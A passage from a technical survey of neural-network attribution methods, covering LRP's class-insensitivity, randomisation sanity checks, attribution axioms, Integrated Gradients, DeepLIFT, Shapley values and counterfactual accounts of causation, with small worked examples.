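| DeepLIFT, which propagates differences from a reference input | Passed | Lets positive and negative relevance mix |

The best evidence for the proposed mechanism is that DeepLIFT also converged when Sixt and colleagues stopped positive and negative relevance from influencing each other. Larger values of α and β weakened the convergence but made the heatmaps noisy.

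### Contrastive and composite rules

Gu and colleagues' remedy was to subtract a second heatmap:

R_contrastive = max(0, R − R_dual).

R is the ordinary LRP heatmap for the class, and R_dual is the heatmap for the opposite of that class. One version computes R_dual by spreading the same score equally over all the other classes, and another by reversing the signs of the last layer's weights. In the zebra photograph, the heatmaps now separated the two animals.

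Suppose the cat score in the enlarged small network is 4. Subtracting the dog's heatmap from the cat's, which each sum to 4, leaves −0.12, 0.04 and 0.08, and the formula replaces the negative number with zero. The contrastive heatmap therefore gives x₃ the most relevance, although x₃ had the least before the subtraction. The total is now 0.12, or 3% of the score, so relevance is no longer conserved. The subtraction makes the remaining difference between the classes visible, but it can't recover differences that the lower layers have already averaged out. Sixt and colleagues likewise object that the underlying convergence remains.

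To test the remedy, Gu and colleagues replaced the 9-by-9-pixel patch around the most relevant point with average values and measured how much the activation for the correct class fell.

| Method that chose the patch | Drop in AlexNet | Drop in VGG16 |
|---|---|---|
| Random position | 0.077 | 0.081 |
| LRP | 0.162 | 0.371 |
| Contrastive LRP, other classes | 0.209 | 0.384 |
| Contrastive LRP, reversed weights | 0.203 | 0.391 |
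| Guided Backpropagation | 0.184 | 0.448 |

Contrastive LRP beat ordinary LRP in both networks. In VGG16, however, the largest drop came from Guided Backpropagation, whose heatmaps barely depend on the last layer. A method can evidently find a pixel that matters to the network without showing which class it matters for. (Most of these photographs contain one main object, so the two are easy to confuse.)

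Composite schemes address the problem earlier in the backward pass by avoiding the z⁺-rule in the fully connected layers, where it mixes relevance most thoroughly. Kohlbrenner and colleagues found that the resulting heatmaps do change with the class. Sixt and Landgraf accept this in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition* but say the improvement is limited. Below the fully connected layers, the z⁺-rule still produces a fixed pattern at each location. If the last convolutional layer is a grid of 8 by 8 locations, changing the class can brighten or darken each of the 64 areas but cannot change the details within them. The heatmap can therefore shift relevance from a zebra to an elephant, but it cannot show which of the zebra's features supported the class. On ResNet-50, which averages over all locations before its output, Sixt and colleagues found that the composite scheme did not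 stop the global convergence.

### What random weights leave in place

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), several of whom developed LRP, defended methods that do badly when the top layers are random in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. They started from a conflict between two tests. Guided Backpropagation and several LRP variants did worse than the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients under randomisation, but clearly better when the researchers blurred the most relevant regions of 1,000 ImageNet photographs and measured the fall in the prediction.

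One of their explanations is that SSIM cannot separate sensitivity to the weights from randomness in the heatmap. If two heatmaps each have a variance of 1 within a patch, the part of SSIM that compares their structure is roughly equal to their covariance. For two heatmaps of independent noise the covariance is about zero, so pure noise gets an almost perfect score for "changing". This favours noisy methods such as the gradient.

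They also argue that randomising the top layers of a network changes it less than one might think. If the lower layers don't respond to a patch of grass, no weights above them can make the output respond to it, so a faithful heatmap should leave the grass blank before and after randomisation. Large activations also tend to remain influential. If one activation is ten times another and both receive random weights from the same normal distribution centred on zero, then when the larger one contributes positively, the smaller one contributes more in only about 3% of cases. In ResNet-34, skip connections carry activations around the randomised layer, and the class scores before and after randomising one late layer were still clearly correlated. The network had changed only partly, so a heatmap that changed completely would have misrepresented it.

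These are good reasons not to rank methods by how much their heatmaps change, but Binder and colleagues accept that the check still works as a yes-or-no test of whether the weights have any effect. Their reply is weaker against the experiments that only switch the class, because the network and its activations stay the same and no random weights are involved. Noise in SSIM doesn't explain those results either, since the failing methods produced nearly identical heatmaps rather than noisy ones.

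In *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, Arras, Osman and Samek offer a defence that does cover the switch of class. They argue that an ordinary image classifier detects the same features whichever class is being explained and combines them into separate scores only at the end, so the heatmaps should be similar. This is reasonable for the location of relevance, but shared features can have opposite effects on two classes, as x₁ does on the cat and dog scores. A rule that assigns only positive relevance to a positive score cannot show this.

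### The dispute over CLEVR-XAI

Arras, Osman and Samek chose question answering because the relevant object then depends on the question as well as the picture. They measured the share of each heatmap's relevance that fell on the object the question was about. For simple questions that the network answered correctly, this share averaged 85% for LRP with α = 1 and β = 0 in the hidden layers, compared with 71% for integrated gradients, 58% for Guided Backpropagation, 49% for the gradient and 9% for Grad-CAM, which had passed Adebayo and colleagues' checks. Because LRP worked well on their 12-layer network, Arras and colleagues concluded that the convergence problem might matter mainly in very deep networks.

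Sixt and Landgraf trained a network of the same type, which answered 93.47% of the questions correctly, and compared 1,000 heatmaps. The relevance moved to other objects when they changed the question, but the heatmaps looked the same when they kept the question and explained a wrong answer of the same kind, such as "cube" instead of "sphere".

Their explanation is that this type of network combines a numerical summary of the question with every pair of image locations well before the final layers. The question therefore changes the activations during the forward pass, and the relevant object already stands out in them. LRP highlights the object based on these activations, even if the backward pass no longer carries information about the answer. Retraining only the final layers for a new task would leave the heatmaps unchanged.

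Both groups' measurements can be right. Evidence for "sphere" and against "cube" lies on the same object, so a heatmap could be in the right place for both answers. The rerun shows that LRP with these settings locates the object the network used but doesn't explain why the network chose one answer over the other. A high localisation score therefore doesn't show what would eliminate the network's score for "sphere".

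### Sensitivity to the class and agreement with removal

Most of these experiments used image classifiers from the 2010s, but the problem has persisted. In *CASE*, Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025) found that many widely used saliency methods still gave nearly identical explanations for competing classes, across several convolutional architectures and datasets. They also propose a contrastive method that isolates the features that distinguish the predicted class. *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2025) introduces a variant of LRP that avoids dividing by values close to zero, and reports that pixels with negative contributions help to locate the object. This fits Sixt and colleagues' view that negative relevance carries information worth keeping.

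Researchers still use the randomisation check, sometimes to support conclusions it can't establish. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to an image model called HiT and finds little similarity between the heatmaps before and after the weights are randomised. The paper takes this as a sign that the highlighted regions "are indeed what the model sees". The result does show that the heatmaps depend on the learned weights, but the same heatmaps with every sign reversed would also depend on them.

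The result can also depend on the task. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), Yona and Greenfeld built images with two objects, only one of which determined the label. On these tasks, both the gradient and Guided Backpropagation passed a modified randomisation check.

The original small network shows how much sensitivity and removal can differ. Its z⁺-rule heatmaps easily pass the sensitivity test because the two classes get very different relevances.

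| Class and quantity | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat, z⁺-rule in both layers | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Cat, leave-one-out effect | 5 | 2 | −3 |
| Dog, z⁺-rule in both layers | 0 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Dog, leave-one-out effect | −4 | 2 | 3 |

For the dog class, the rule gives x₁ no relevance, although removing x₁ raises the dog score from 1 to 5. The rule also ranks x₂ above x₃, although removing x₃ lowers the score more.

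## Axioms for attribution and the methods built on them

Every division of a score corresponds to some root point, so choosing between divisions requires another criterion. Economists face a similar problem when dividing the cost of a service among several people. They list properties, called axioms, that a fair division should have, and work out which divisions satisfy all of them. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, applied this approach to neural networks because they could not think of an experiment that separated an attribution method's errors from the network's errors or from the effects of unnatural test images.

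### Six axioms

In the table, f is the score as a function of the input, x is the actual input and x′ is the baseline.

| Axiom | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The relevances add up to f(x) − f(x′). | With a zero baseline, the relevances in the small network total 4. |
| Sensitivity | If x and x′ differ in one input only, and f(x) ≠ f(x′), that input has non-zero relevance. | f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x) rises from 0 to 1 between x′ = 0 and x = 2. The gradient at 2 is zero, so it violates the axiom. |
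| Dummy | If f does not depend on an input, that input has zero relevance. | A fourth input with zero weights gets nothing. |
| Symmetry | If swapping two inputs never changes f, and they have equal values in x and equal values in x′, their relevances are equal. | For f = x₁ + x₂ at (1, 1) with a zero baseline, each input gets 1. |
| Linearity | The relevances for af + bg are a times those for f plus b times those for g. | The relevances for 2h₁ − h₂ are twice those for h₁ minus those for h₂. |
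| Implementation invariance | Two networks that give the same output for every input get the same relevances. | Replacing a hidden unit with two copies, each with half the outgoing weight, changes no input's relevance. |

These axioms exclude some rules, whereas the existence of a root excludes none. Giving every pixel an equal share violates the dummy axiom, and giving the whole score to the first pixel violates symmetry. The z⁺-rule violates linearity. It gives relevances of 1.5, 1.5 and 0 for h₁ alone, and 0, 1.33 and 0.67 for h₂ alone. By linearity, the score 2h₁ − h₂ should get 3, 1.67 and −0.67, but using the rule in both layers gives 2, 2 and 0.

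Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, point out that completeness does not generally imply sensitivity. For example, a rule that always attributes the whole change in output to the first input is complete, but it violates sensitivity when the change came from the second input alone.

### Integrated Gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues used the axioms to design a method called Integrated Gradients. It moves from the baseline to the actual input in a straight line, averages each input's slope along the way, and multiplies the average by the distance the input has moved:

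Rᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα.

In practice, a sum over 20 to 300 points on the line approximates the integral, at the cost of one gradient calculation per point.

In the small network with a zero baseline, the input at a fraction α of the path is (α, 2α, α), which gives h₁ = 3α and h₂ = 2α. Both units stay on along the whole path, so the slopes stay at 5, 1 and −3, and the relevances are 5, 2 and −3. The same argument works for any ReLU network without biases. Shrinking the whole input shrinks every activation in proportion without switching any unit off, so Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline always equals gradient times input, and therefore the 0-rule of LRP. For these networks, an argument for Integrated Gradients also supports the 0-rule over the rules that LRP's developers recommend for cleaner heatmaps.

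Biases break this equality. With a bias of −1.5 in h₁, that unit switches on only at α = 0.5. The relevances are then 3, 0 and −2, the same as under the 0-rule with the bias left out of the denominator.

Integrated Gradients represents removal with a baseline and moves all the inputs toward it together, so it never evaluates the actual input with a single feature missing. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that has a score near zero and carries no signal, such as a black image or, for text, a vector of zeros in place of each word. The baseline should carry no signal because one can slightly perturb a picture of a microscope until its "elephant" score is zero, and the relevances would then reflect oddities of that picture. A black baseline gives no relevance to any black pixel, because xᵢ − x′ᵢ = 0 there. Lundstrom and colleagues illustrate this problem with a network that recognises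 a blackbird.

### DeepLIFT

*Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) describes DeepLIFT, which also needs a baseline, called a reference, but uses a single backward pass. DeepLIFT runs the network on the actual input and on the reference, and records how much each activation differs between the two runs. It then divides the difference between the two scores layer by layer, as LRP divides the score itself.

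In a linear step, an input with weight w that differs from its reference by Δx contributes wΔx. At a ReLU, the Rescale rule multiplies every contribution by Δh/Δz, where Δz and Δh are the differences from reference in the incoming sum and the activation. With a zero reference, this ratio is 3/3 for h₁ and 2/2 for h₂, so the relevances are again 5, 2 and −3.

In DeepLIFT, a hidden unit's removed state is its activation on the reference input. All these activations come from one reference input, which avoids a weakness of deep Taylor decomposition, where each hidden unit can have a different root. The user must still choose the reference. Shrikumar and colleagues used zeros for handwritten digits, because the background is zero. For DNA sequences they used the average frequencies of the four letters, or many shuffled copies of the sequence.

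A second rule, RevealCancel, separates positive from negative contributions at each ReLU. The positive contributions to h₁ total 4, and the only negative one is −1. Adding the positive ones first raises h₁ by 4, but adding them after the negative one raises it from 0 to 3. RevealCancel averages the two increases and credits the positive contributions with 3.5 and the negative one with −0.5. Doing the same for h₂ gives the inputs relevances of 4, 1.83 and −1.83.

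Shrikumar and colleagues introduced RevealCancel for functions such as min(x₁, x₂), where Rescale and Integrated Gradients attribute the whole output to the smaller input and RevealCancel splits it equally between the two. On the DNA task, however, the attributions were less noisy when they kept Rescale in the convolutional layers and used RevealCancel elsewhere. LRP's composite schemes also use different rules in different layers.

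### Shapley values

Lloyd Shapley proposed his method in 1953 for sharing the proceeds of a cooperative game among its players. In attribution, the inputs are the players, and v(S) is the score when only the inputs in the set S are present. The Shapley value of input i is

Rᵢ = Σ_S [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × (v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)),

where n is the number of inputs, |S| is the size of S, and S runs over all sets that leave out i. Equivalently, one can add the inputs one at a time in every possible order and average what each adds. With absent inputs set to zero, the small network gives the following amounts.

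| Order of adding | x₁ adds | x₂ adds | x₃ adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁, x₂, x₃ | 4 | 3 | −3 |
| x₁, x₃, x₂ | 4 | 2 | −2 |
| x₂, x₁, x₃ | 5 | 2 | −3 |
| x₂, x₃, x₁ | 5 | 2 | −3 |
| x₃, x₁, x₂ | 3 | 2 | −1 |
| x₃, x₂, x₁ | 5 | 0 | −1 |
| Average | 13/3 | 11/6 | −13/6 |

A feature's leave-one-out effect is the change in the model's output when that feature is added after all the others. The Shapley value is a weighted average of this effect and the feature's effects when added to smaller sets of the other features, most of which leave out several features. It therefore uses more removals than any other method here, but it does not give the result of any single removal.

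| Method, with a zero baseline | Removed state | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | The baseline, approached by all inputs together | 5 | 2 | −3 |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale | Each unit's activation on the reference input | 5 | 2 | −3 |
| DeepLIFT, RevealCancel | Each unit's activation on the reference input | 4 | 1.83 | −1.83 |
| Shapley values | Every mixture of actual and baseline values | 4.33 | 1.83 | −2.17 |
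| Leave-one-out effect | The baseline value for one input at a time | 5 | 2 | −3 |

Each of the five rows sums to 4. Integrated Gradients agrees with the leave-one-out effects at this input but not at others. At (3, 2, 0), x₁ has an Integrated Gradients relevance of 12 and a Shapley value of 13, but removing it lowers the score by 14.

### What the Shapley theorem settles

The Shapley value is the only division that satisfies completeness, dummy, symmetry and linearity when these axioms are applied to the game v. The small network illustrates why. Each of its eight scores is a sum of amounts assigned to groups of inputs, and a group's amount counts only when all its inputs are present. The amounts are 4 for x₁, 2 for x₂ and −1 for x₃. The pairs x₁x₂, x₁x₃ and x₂x₃ add 1, −1 and −2, and the full group adds 1.

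The dummy axiom assigns nothing to inputs outside a group, completeness assigns the whole amount to the group's members, and symmetry divides it equally among them. By linearity, an input's attribution is the sum of its shares across the groups, which for x₁ is 4 + 1/2 − 1/2 + 1/3 = 13/3. Symmetry is essential here because always adding the inputs in the order x₁, x₂, x₃ satisfies the other three axioms but gives attributions of 4, 3 and −3.

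The theorem applies once the eight scores are fixed, and those scores depend on how one removes an input. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), which introduced SHAP, therefore states its uniqueness theorem for a given way of turning "present" and "absent" into actual inputs. In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) list several ways from the literature to do this and argue that their different results make the uniqueness claim meaningless.

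Conditional averaging satisfies the dummy axiom for the game v but can violate it for the network f. Sundararajan and Najmi trained a linear model on ten measurements from 442 diabetes patients, and the model used only three of them. Conditional Shapley values gave the seven unused measurements non-zero relevance. When they added a tiny amount of noise to the data, all ten measurements got identical relevance. After that, no two patients had exactly the same value for any measurement, so any one measurement identified the patient, and whichever measurement came first in an order received the whole difference.

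Using a fixed baseline avoids this, and Sundararajan and Najmi prefer it, but the choice of baseline needs justification. They suggest choosing one that suits the reader's purpose. If a rejected loan applicant cannot change their age, the baseline can keep the applicant's actual age, which then gets zero relevance. Treating x₁ this way in the small network gives the baseline (1, 0, 0). The score there is 4, the same as at the input, so the relevances must sum to zero. The Shapley values are 0, 2.5 and −2.5, and Integrated Gradients gives 0, 2.67 and −2.67. Both methods satisfy the axioms as well as before, but x₁, previously the most relevant input, now has zero relevance.

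Researchers have not agreed on one game since then. Besides random and conditional replacements, *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025) lists replacements that follow the data's causal structure as a third common option. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) calls the conditional version standard and sets aside the main alternative.

Continuous inputs introduce a further choice, because an input can be partly present. For example, the function (x₁ + x₂)³ at (5, 1) with a zero baseline has a total of 216, of which x₁ alone produces 125, x₂ alone produces 1, and the two together produce the remaining 90. Shapley values split the 90 equally and give 170 and 46. Integrated Gradients gives 180 and 36, in the same ratio as the inputs. Sundararajan and Najmi trace the difference to two additional axioms. Shapley values satisfy demand monotonicity,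 meaning that raising an input never lowers its relevance if the function never decreases in that input. Integrated Gradients satisfies proportionality, meaning that relevances are proportional to the inputs whenever the function depends only on their sum and the baseline is zero.

Sundararajan and Najmi find the proportional result slightly more principled here, but neither axiom is obvious enough to settle the matter. *Aumann-SHAP* (2026) criticises the equal split for ignoring how the function behaves between the two points, but that behaviour is irrelevant when removal is all or nothing.

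### The disputed uniqueness of Integrated Gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues also claimed uniqueness for their own method. A path method follows a path from the baseline to the input and, for each feature, adds up the output's slope times the feature's change along the way. They claimed that only path methods satisfy completeness, linearity, dummy and implementation invariance, and that the straight line, which their method uses, is the only single path that also satisfies symmetry. They acknowledged that averages over several paths, including Shapley values, satisfy all these axioms too.

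They took the first part of the claim from a theorem about cost sharing, but Lundstrom and colleagues showed that the theorem does not carry over to neural networks. In cost sharing, higher demand never lowers the total cost, and nobody pays a negative share. Class scores can fall when an input rises, so relevances must be allowed to be negative, which also allows paths that double back.

Such a path can give strange results. For example, the score could be x₁x₂, with the input at (1, 1) and a zero baseline. The path could go once around the square, from (0, 0) through (1, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 1) back to (0, 0), and then through (1, 0) to (1, 1). The relevance of x₂ increases by 1 each of the two times x₂ rises while x₁ is 1, and the relevance of x₁ decreases by 1 when x₁ falls while x₂ is 1. The final relevances are −1 for x₁ and 2 for x₂. They add up to the score of 1, and the procedure satisfies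 all four axioms, but x₁ gets negative relevance even though increasing it never lowers the score on this square.

Lundstrom and colleagues repair the theorem by adding an axiom called non-decreasing positivity, which says that no input may receive negative relevance if the score never falls as inputs move from the baseline towards their actual values. For smooth functions, the methods that satisfy this axiom along with completeness, linearity and dummy are exactly those that average path attributions over paths on which no input reverses direction. The result extends to ReLU networks under a condition on where the paths cross the borders between linear regions.

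The new axiom is reasonable, and the repaired theorem excludes many methods. But it leaves a large family that includes Integrated Gradients and Shapley values, which give x₁ in the small network relevances of 5 and 4.33, respectively. Lundstrom and colleagues also mention earlier work showing that other single paths, less simple than the straight line, satisfy all six axioms in the table.

### Two networks with the same function

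Integrated Gradients satisfies implementation invariance because it uses only the slopes of the overall function. DeepLIFT and most LRP rules work unit by unit, so rearranging the units can change their results. Sundararajan and colleagues demonstrate this with two small networks:

f = max(0, max(0, x₁) − 1 − max(0, x₂))

g = max(0, max(0, x₁ − 1) − max(0, x₂))

The two agree for every input because they use the same formula when x₁ is at least 1 and both give zero when x₁ is smaller. At (3, 1) both give 1, and with a zero baseline the relevances are as follows.

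| Method | x₁ and x₂ in f | x₁ and x₂ in g |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 1.5, −0.5 | 1.5, −0.5 |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale | 1.5, −0.5 | 2, −1 |
| LRP 0-rule, biases left out of the denominators | 1.5, −0.5 | 2, −1 |
| LRP 0-rule, biases in the denominators | 3, −1 | 3, −1 |

In g, the bias reduces the contribution of x₁ before x₂ enters the calculation. In f, the bias enters at the last unit, where the Rescale rule halves the contributions of both inputs. Sundararajan and colleagues' criticism does not apply to every form of LRP, as the bottom row shows. When the denominators include the biases, the 0-rule equals gradient times input in any ReLU network, so its attributions cannot depend on how the network is implemented.

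The z⁺-rule can depend on the implementation even without biases. In the small network, it divides the value of h₁ = max(0, 2x₁ + x₂ − x₃) among x₁, x₂ and x₃ as 1.5, 1.5 and 0. Another network could first compute a = max(0, x₂ − x₃) and b = max(0, x₃ − x₂), then h₁ = max(0, 2x₁ + a − b). This gives the same h₁ for every input, but the relevances become 2, 1 and 0.

Sundararajan and Najmi found the same flaw in a method that applies Shapley values layer by layer. For the function x₁x₂x₃, with all inputs at 1 and a baseline of zero, the method gives x₃ half the total if the network multiplies x₁ and x₂ first, and a quarter if it multiplies x₂ and x₃ first. Shapley values computed on the whole function give each input a third.

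One defence of this dependence is that an explanation should describe how the network reached its score, and two networks can reach the same score differently. In the rearranged version of h₁, x₃ cancels part of x₂ before x₁ enters the sum, and the relevances of 2, 1 and 0 describe that step reasonably well. The defence is clearly right for hidden activations, because networks with different hidden units cannot have the same hidden relevances. Lundstrom and colleagues define attribution without reference to the implementation but allow that a definition could include it, and they use a version of Integrated Gradients that assigns relevance to hidden neurons.

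Implementation-dependent relevances for inputs cannot be justified by removal. Two networks that compute the same function respond identically to every change of the input. In both versions, the leave-one-out effects of x₁, x₂ and x₃ on h₁ are 2, 2 and −1. If a method gives the two versions different relevances, the difference cannot reflect the effect of removing an input. Anyone who defends such relevances therefore has to give up the counterfactual reading, or at least say which internal intervention they describe.

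### Questions that complete relevances cannot answer

Relevances that satisfy the axioms don't always show how the network would behave, which limits the axioms' usefulness. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove this for some questions about the network's behavior in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. Their theorem covers methods, including Integrated Gradients and SHAP, that are complete and satisfy a weak form of linearity, meaning that if the score is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature's relevance depends only on its own function.

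The user in their theorem sees only the relevances and wants to know what happens when one feature changes by at most δ, for instance whether the score rises or falls. There are two main assumptions:

- The feature varies continuously, and at least part of the baseline distribution lies outside the range of changes in question.
- The possible models include ones with the behaviour in question inside that range and a simple piecewise linear shape outside it. ReLU networks of moderate size meet this condition.

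Suppose a test based on the relevances recognises each model with a rising score with probability at least p, and each model with a falling score with probability at least q. By the theorem, p + q is at most 1, which is the same sum that flipping a coin achieves.

For a model f with a single input, a baseline of 0 and an actual value of 1, completeness fixes the relevance at f(1) − f(0). Suppose one model's output rises steadily from 0 to 1 between these points, while another's rises from 0 to 1.5 at the halfway point and then falls to 1. The relevance is 1 in both cases, although a small increase from the actual value raises the first model's output and lowers the second's. More generally, Bilodeau and colleagues show that a model can be adjusted near the baseline to combine any behaviour near the input with any relevance. The gradient avoids this problem for sufficiently small changes because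 it does not depend on the baseline.

This is a worst-case result, and attributions might be more reliable on real networks. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also studied a simple family of models, axⁿ − x, where the coefficient a is drawn from a normal distribution. For certain baselines, the sign of the relevance disagreed with the sign of the slope between a quarter and half of the time. They then trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets and varied individual features by up to a tenth of their range. In almost all cases, SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than guessing at predicting whether to raise or lower a feature and at detecting whether the output was sensitive to it. Gradients and other local methods did much better on some tabular tasks, but no method worked well on images.

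The theorem does not directly refute the removal argument, because removing a feature usually means moving it all the way to the baseline, outside the range in question. A complete method gives the exact effect of removal when there is one input, but can miss it entirely when there are two. For example, if the score is 2x₁x₂ − x₁, the input is (1, 1) and the baseline is zero, Integrated Gradients and Shapley values both give x₁ a relevance of 0 and x₂ a relevance of 1. Yet setting x₁ to zero lowers the score from 1 to 0. x₁ gets a relevance of 0 because it lowers the score when x₂ is absent and raises it by the same amount when x₂ is present. Bilodeau and colleagues describe a study of clinical trials that made this inference, concluding from Shapley values near zero that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the measured outcome.

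An alternative is to run the model on changed inputs. If the output cannot change faster than a known rate L, and some change of at most δ to a feature changes the output by at least ε, then n random trials detect the effect with probability 1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ. When 2ε/(Lδ) is 0.1, 22 trials are enough for a 90% chance of detection. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features changed together, reaching about 20,000 in one example with ten features.

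Later papers sometimes overstate the theorem. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) describes it as a proof that completeness and linearity cannot coexist, but Integrated Gradients satisfies both. The paper's own computer-checked theorem concerns retraining. When two features are strongly correlated, equally good models can rank them in opposite orders, so no ranking can match each model, stay the same after retraining and avoid ties. The paper reports unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. This instability is a serious problem for learning about the data from one model, but it matters less for explaining a particular network, since two retrained networks may really rely on different features.

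Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, argue that the axioms are too restrictive. They prove that the relevances from any method satisfying completeness, dummy and linearity equal the gradient times the distance from the baseline, plus a remainder. If the method also responds smoothly to changes in the model, the model's curvature limits the remainder. For nearly linear models, all such methods therefore give nearly the same relevances and share the known faults of gradient times input. In a ReLU network, the curvature is concentrated at the borders between linear regions, and in the small network those borders account for the whole difference between the Shapley values and 5, 2 and −3.

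Taimeskhanov and Garreau keep only linearity. They choose relevances for simple functions, which are 1 inside a box and 0 outside, and build other functions from these. With one natural choice and two inputs between 0 and 1, the relevance of x₁ is the score averaged over all values of x₂, with x₁ held fixed. The relevances no longer have to add up to a particular total. For 2x₁x₂ − x₁ at (1, 1), the relevance of x₁ is still zero.

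## What a removal shows about causes

Axioms restrict how a method may divide a score, but they do not show that an input with a large share caused the score. Removal seems to fill this gap because people tend to think of a cause as something without which the effect would not have happened. Philosophers have long known that this idea can fail when a cause has a substitute, which is common in neural networks.

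### Causes as things that make a difference

*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) traces the counterfactual idea of causation from David Hume to current research on neural networks. In 1748 Hume described a cause as something without which its effect would never have come about. David Lewis made this precise in 1973. An event E causally depends on an event C if E would have occurred if C had, and would not have occurred if C had not. Lewis held that such dependence is enough for causation but not required, because C can also cause E through a chain of events, each of which depends on the one before.

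A leave-one-out effect measures this kind of dependence for a score instead of an event. Covert and colleagues point out that feature removal is an application of John Stuart Mill's method of difference, which compares two cases that are alike in all but one circumstance. Psychologists call the same reasoning a subtractive counterfactual, in which a person imagines a situation with one event removed. Covert and colleagues think this explains why so many computer scientists arrived at removal without having read any psychology.

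They also look to psychology for guidance on what to imagine in place of the missing event. People who mentally undo an accident tend to replace whatever was surprising with something more ordinary, which resembles conditional averaging. But this finding is about how people assign blame and does not show which replacement reveals how a network works.

### Two functions with the same shares

Two small functions show what a single removal can miss:

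AND(x₁, x₂) = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)

OR(x₁, x₂) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x₁ − x₂)

For two binary inputs, AND outputs 1 only when both are 1, and OR outputs 1 when at least one is. Both functions output 1 at (1, 1).

| At (1, 1), with zero as the baseline | AND | OR |
|---|---|---|
| Score with only one input present | 0 | 1 |
| Effect of removing one input | 1 | 0 |
| Effect of removing both inputs | 1 | 1 |
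| Shapley values of x₁ and x₂ | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2 |
| LRP 0-rule, biases in the denominators | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |

Each input is necessary but not sufficient for AND, and sufficient but not necessary for OR. The Shapley value averages what an input adds alone and what it adds to the other input. These are 0 and 1 for AND, and 1 and 0 for OR, so each input gets 1/2 in both cases. Integrated Gradients also gives 1/2 because the slopes of AND are 1 only on the second half of the path from the baseline, and those of OR only on the first half.

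No other complete and symmetric method would distinguish the two functions either. Both functions treat their inputs alike and rise by 1 from the baseline, so completeness and symmetry require each input to receive 1/2. The 0-rule does distinguish them, but only because the biases receive relevance −1 in one function and 1 in the other, so the relevances of the inputs no longer add up to the score.

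The zeros in the OR column are also a problem for removal itself, because they make each input look irrelevant even though removing both eliminates the score. Removing one feature at a time will miss this kind of case, which is called overdetermination.

Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Sufficiency*, argue that explanations of time-series classifiers have concentrated on sufficiency and neglected necessity. They ask how likely it is both that keeping only the selected parts of a signal preserves the prediction and that removing those parts changes it. By that combined standard, no single input qualifies in either AND or OR, while the pair qualifies in both. In their example, two segments of a heart trace are each sufficient for a diagnosis of infarction, but only one of them changes the diagnosis when masked. This is possible if the rest of the trace counts against the diagnosis.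 A method that looked only for sufficient segments could select either one.

### Actual causation and degrees of responsibility

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed a definition of actual causation that can handle overdetermined outcomes. It tests a possible cause under a contingency, which is a hypothetical change to some of the other variables. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, give three conditions for X = x to be a cause of an outcome:

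1. X actually had the value x, and the outcome occurred.
2. Under some contingency, changing X prevents the outcome, while leaving X at x preserves it. The outcome must also survive when any of the variables outside the contingency return to their actual values.
3. If X stands for several variables, no smaller group of them meets the second condition.

Suppose the outcome is a score above zero. In OR, the score depends on x₁ under the contingency x₂ = 0, so x₁ is a cause. By the same argument, x₂ is also a cause. In AND, both inputs are causes without any contingency.

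Chockler and Halpern define an input's degree of responsibility as 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other variables that must change before the outcome depends on that input. If a candidate wins by 11 votes to 0, five other voters must switch before any one vote is decisive, so each voter has a responsibility of 1/6. If the candidate wins 6 to 5, each of the six voters who chose the winner has a responsibility of 1. Under this definition, each input of AND has a responsibility of 1 and each input of OR has a responsibility of 1/2, so the measure distinguishes the two functions.

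However, responsibilities are not shares of a fixed total, since they add up to 2 for AND and 1 for OR. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) describes a unanimous vote in which one person controls eight votes and another controls three. The first person's responsibility is 1, and the second's is 1/2 because the smaller block becomes decisive once the larger one splits evenly.

If the only change allowed is setting inputs to zero, the responsibilities in the three-input network at (1, 2, 1) are 1 for x₁, 1/3 for x₂ and 0 for x₃. The score depends on x₂ only after both other inputs are set to zero. Responsibility measures how easily the score could have come to depend on each input. It doesn't measure how many of the 4 points an input supplied, or show that x₃ lowers the score.

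### Causes that prevent their substitutes from acting

Philosophers distinguish overdetermination from preemption, where one cause acts and thereby keeps a second one from acting. In the standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock arrives first. The bottle would have broken without her throw, yet only her rock broke it. The following network has the same structure:

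s = max(0, x₁)

b = max(0, x₂ − 2x₁)

y = s + b

At (1, 1), s is 1 and produces the whole score of 1, while b is off. If we remove x₁, b switches on and the score stays at 1. Removing x₂ also leaves the score at 1.

Under Halpern and Pearl's second condition, x₁ is a cause and x₂ is not, which matches intuition. Under the contingency x₁ = 0, the score depends on x₂, but returning b to its actual value of 0 eliminates the score even with x₂ present. In a model without the hidden units, the two inputs would have the same causal status, as they do in OR.

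Halpern later modified the definition so that a contingency can hold other variables only at their actual values. *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* (2026) uses this version. With x₂ held at its actual value, 1, changing x₁ has no effect on OR, so only the pair of inputs is a cause.
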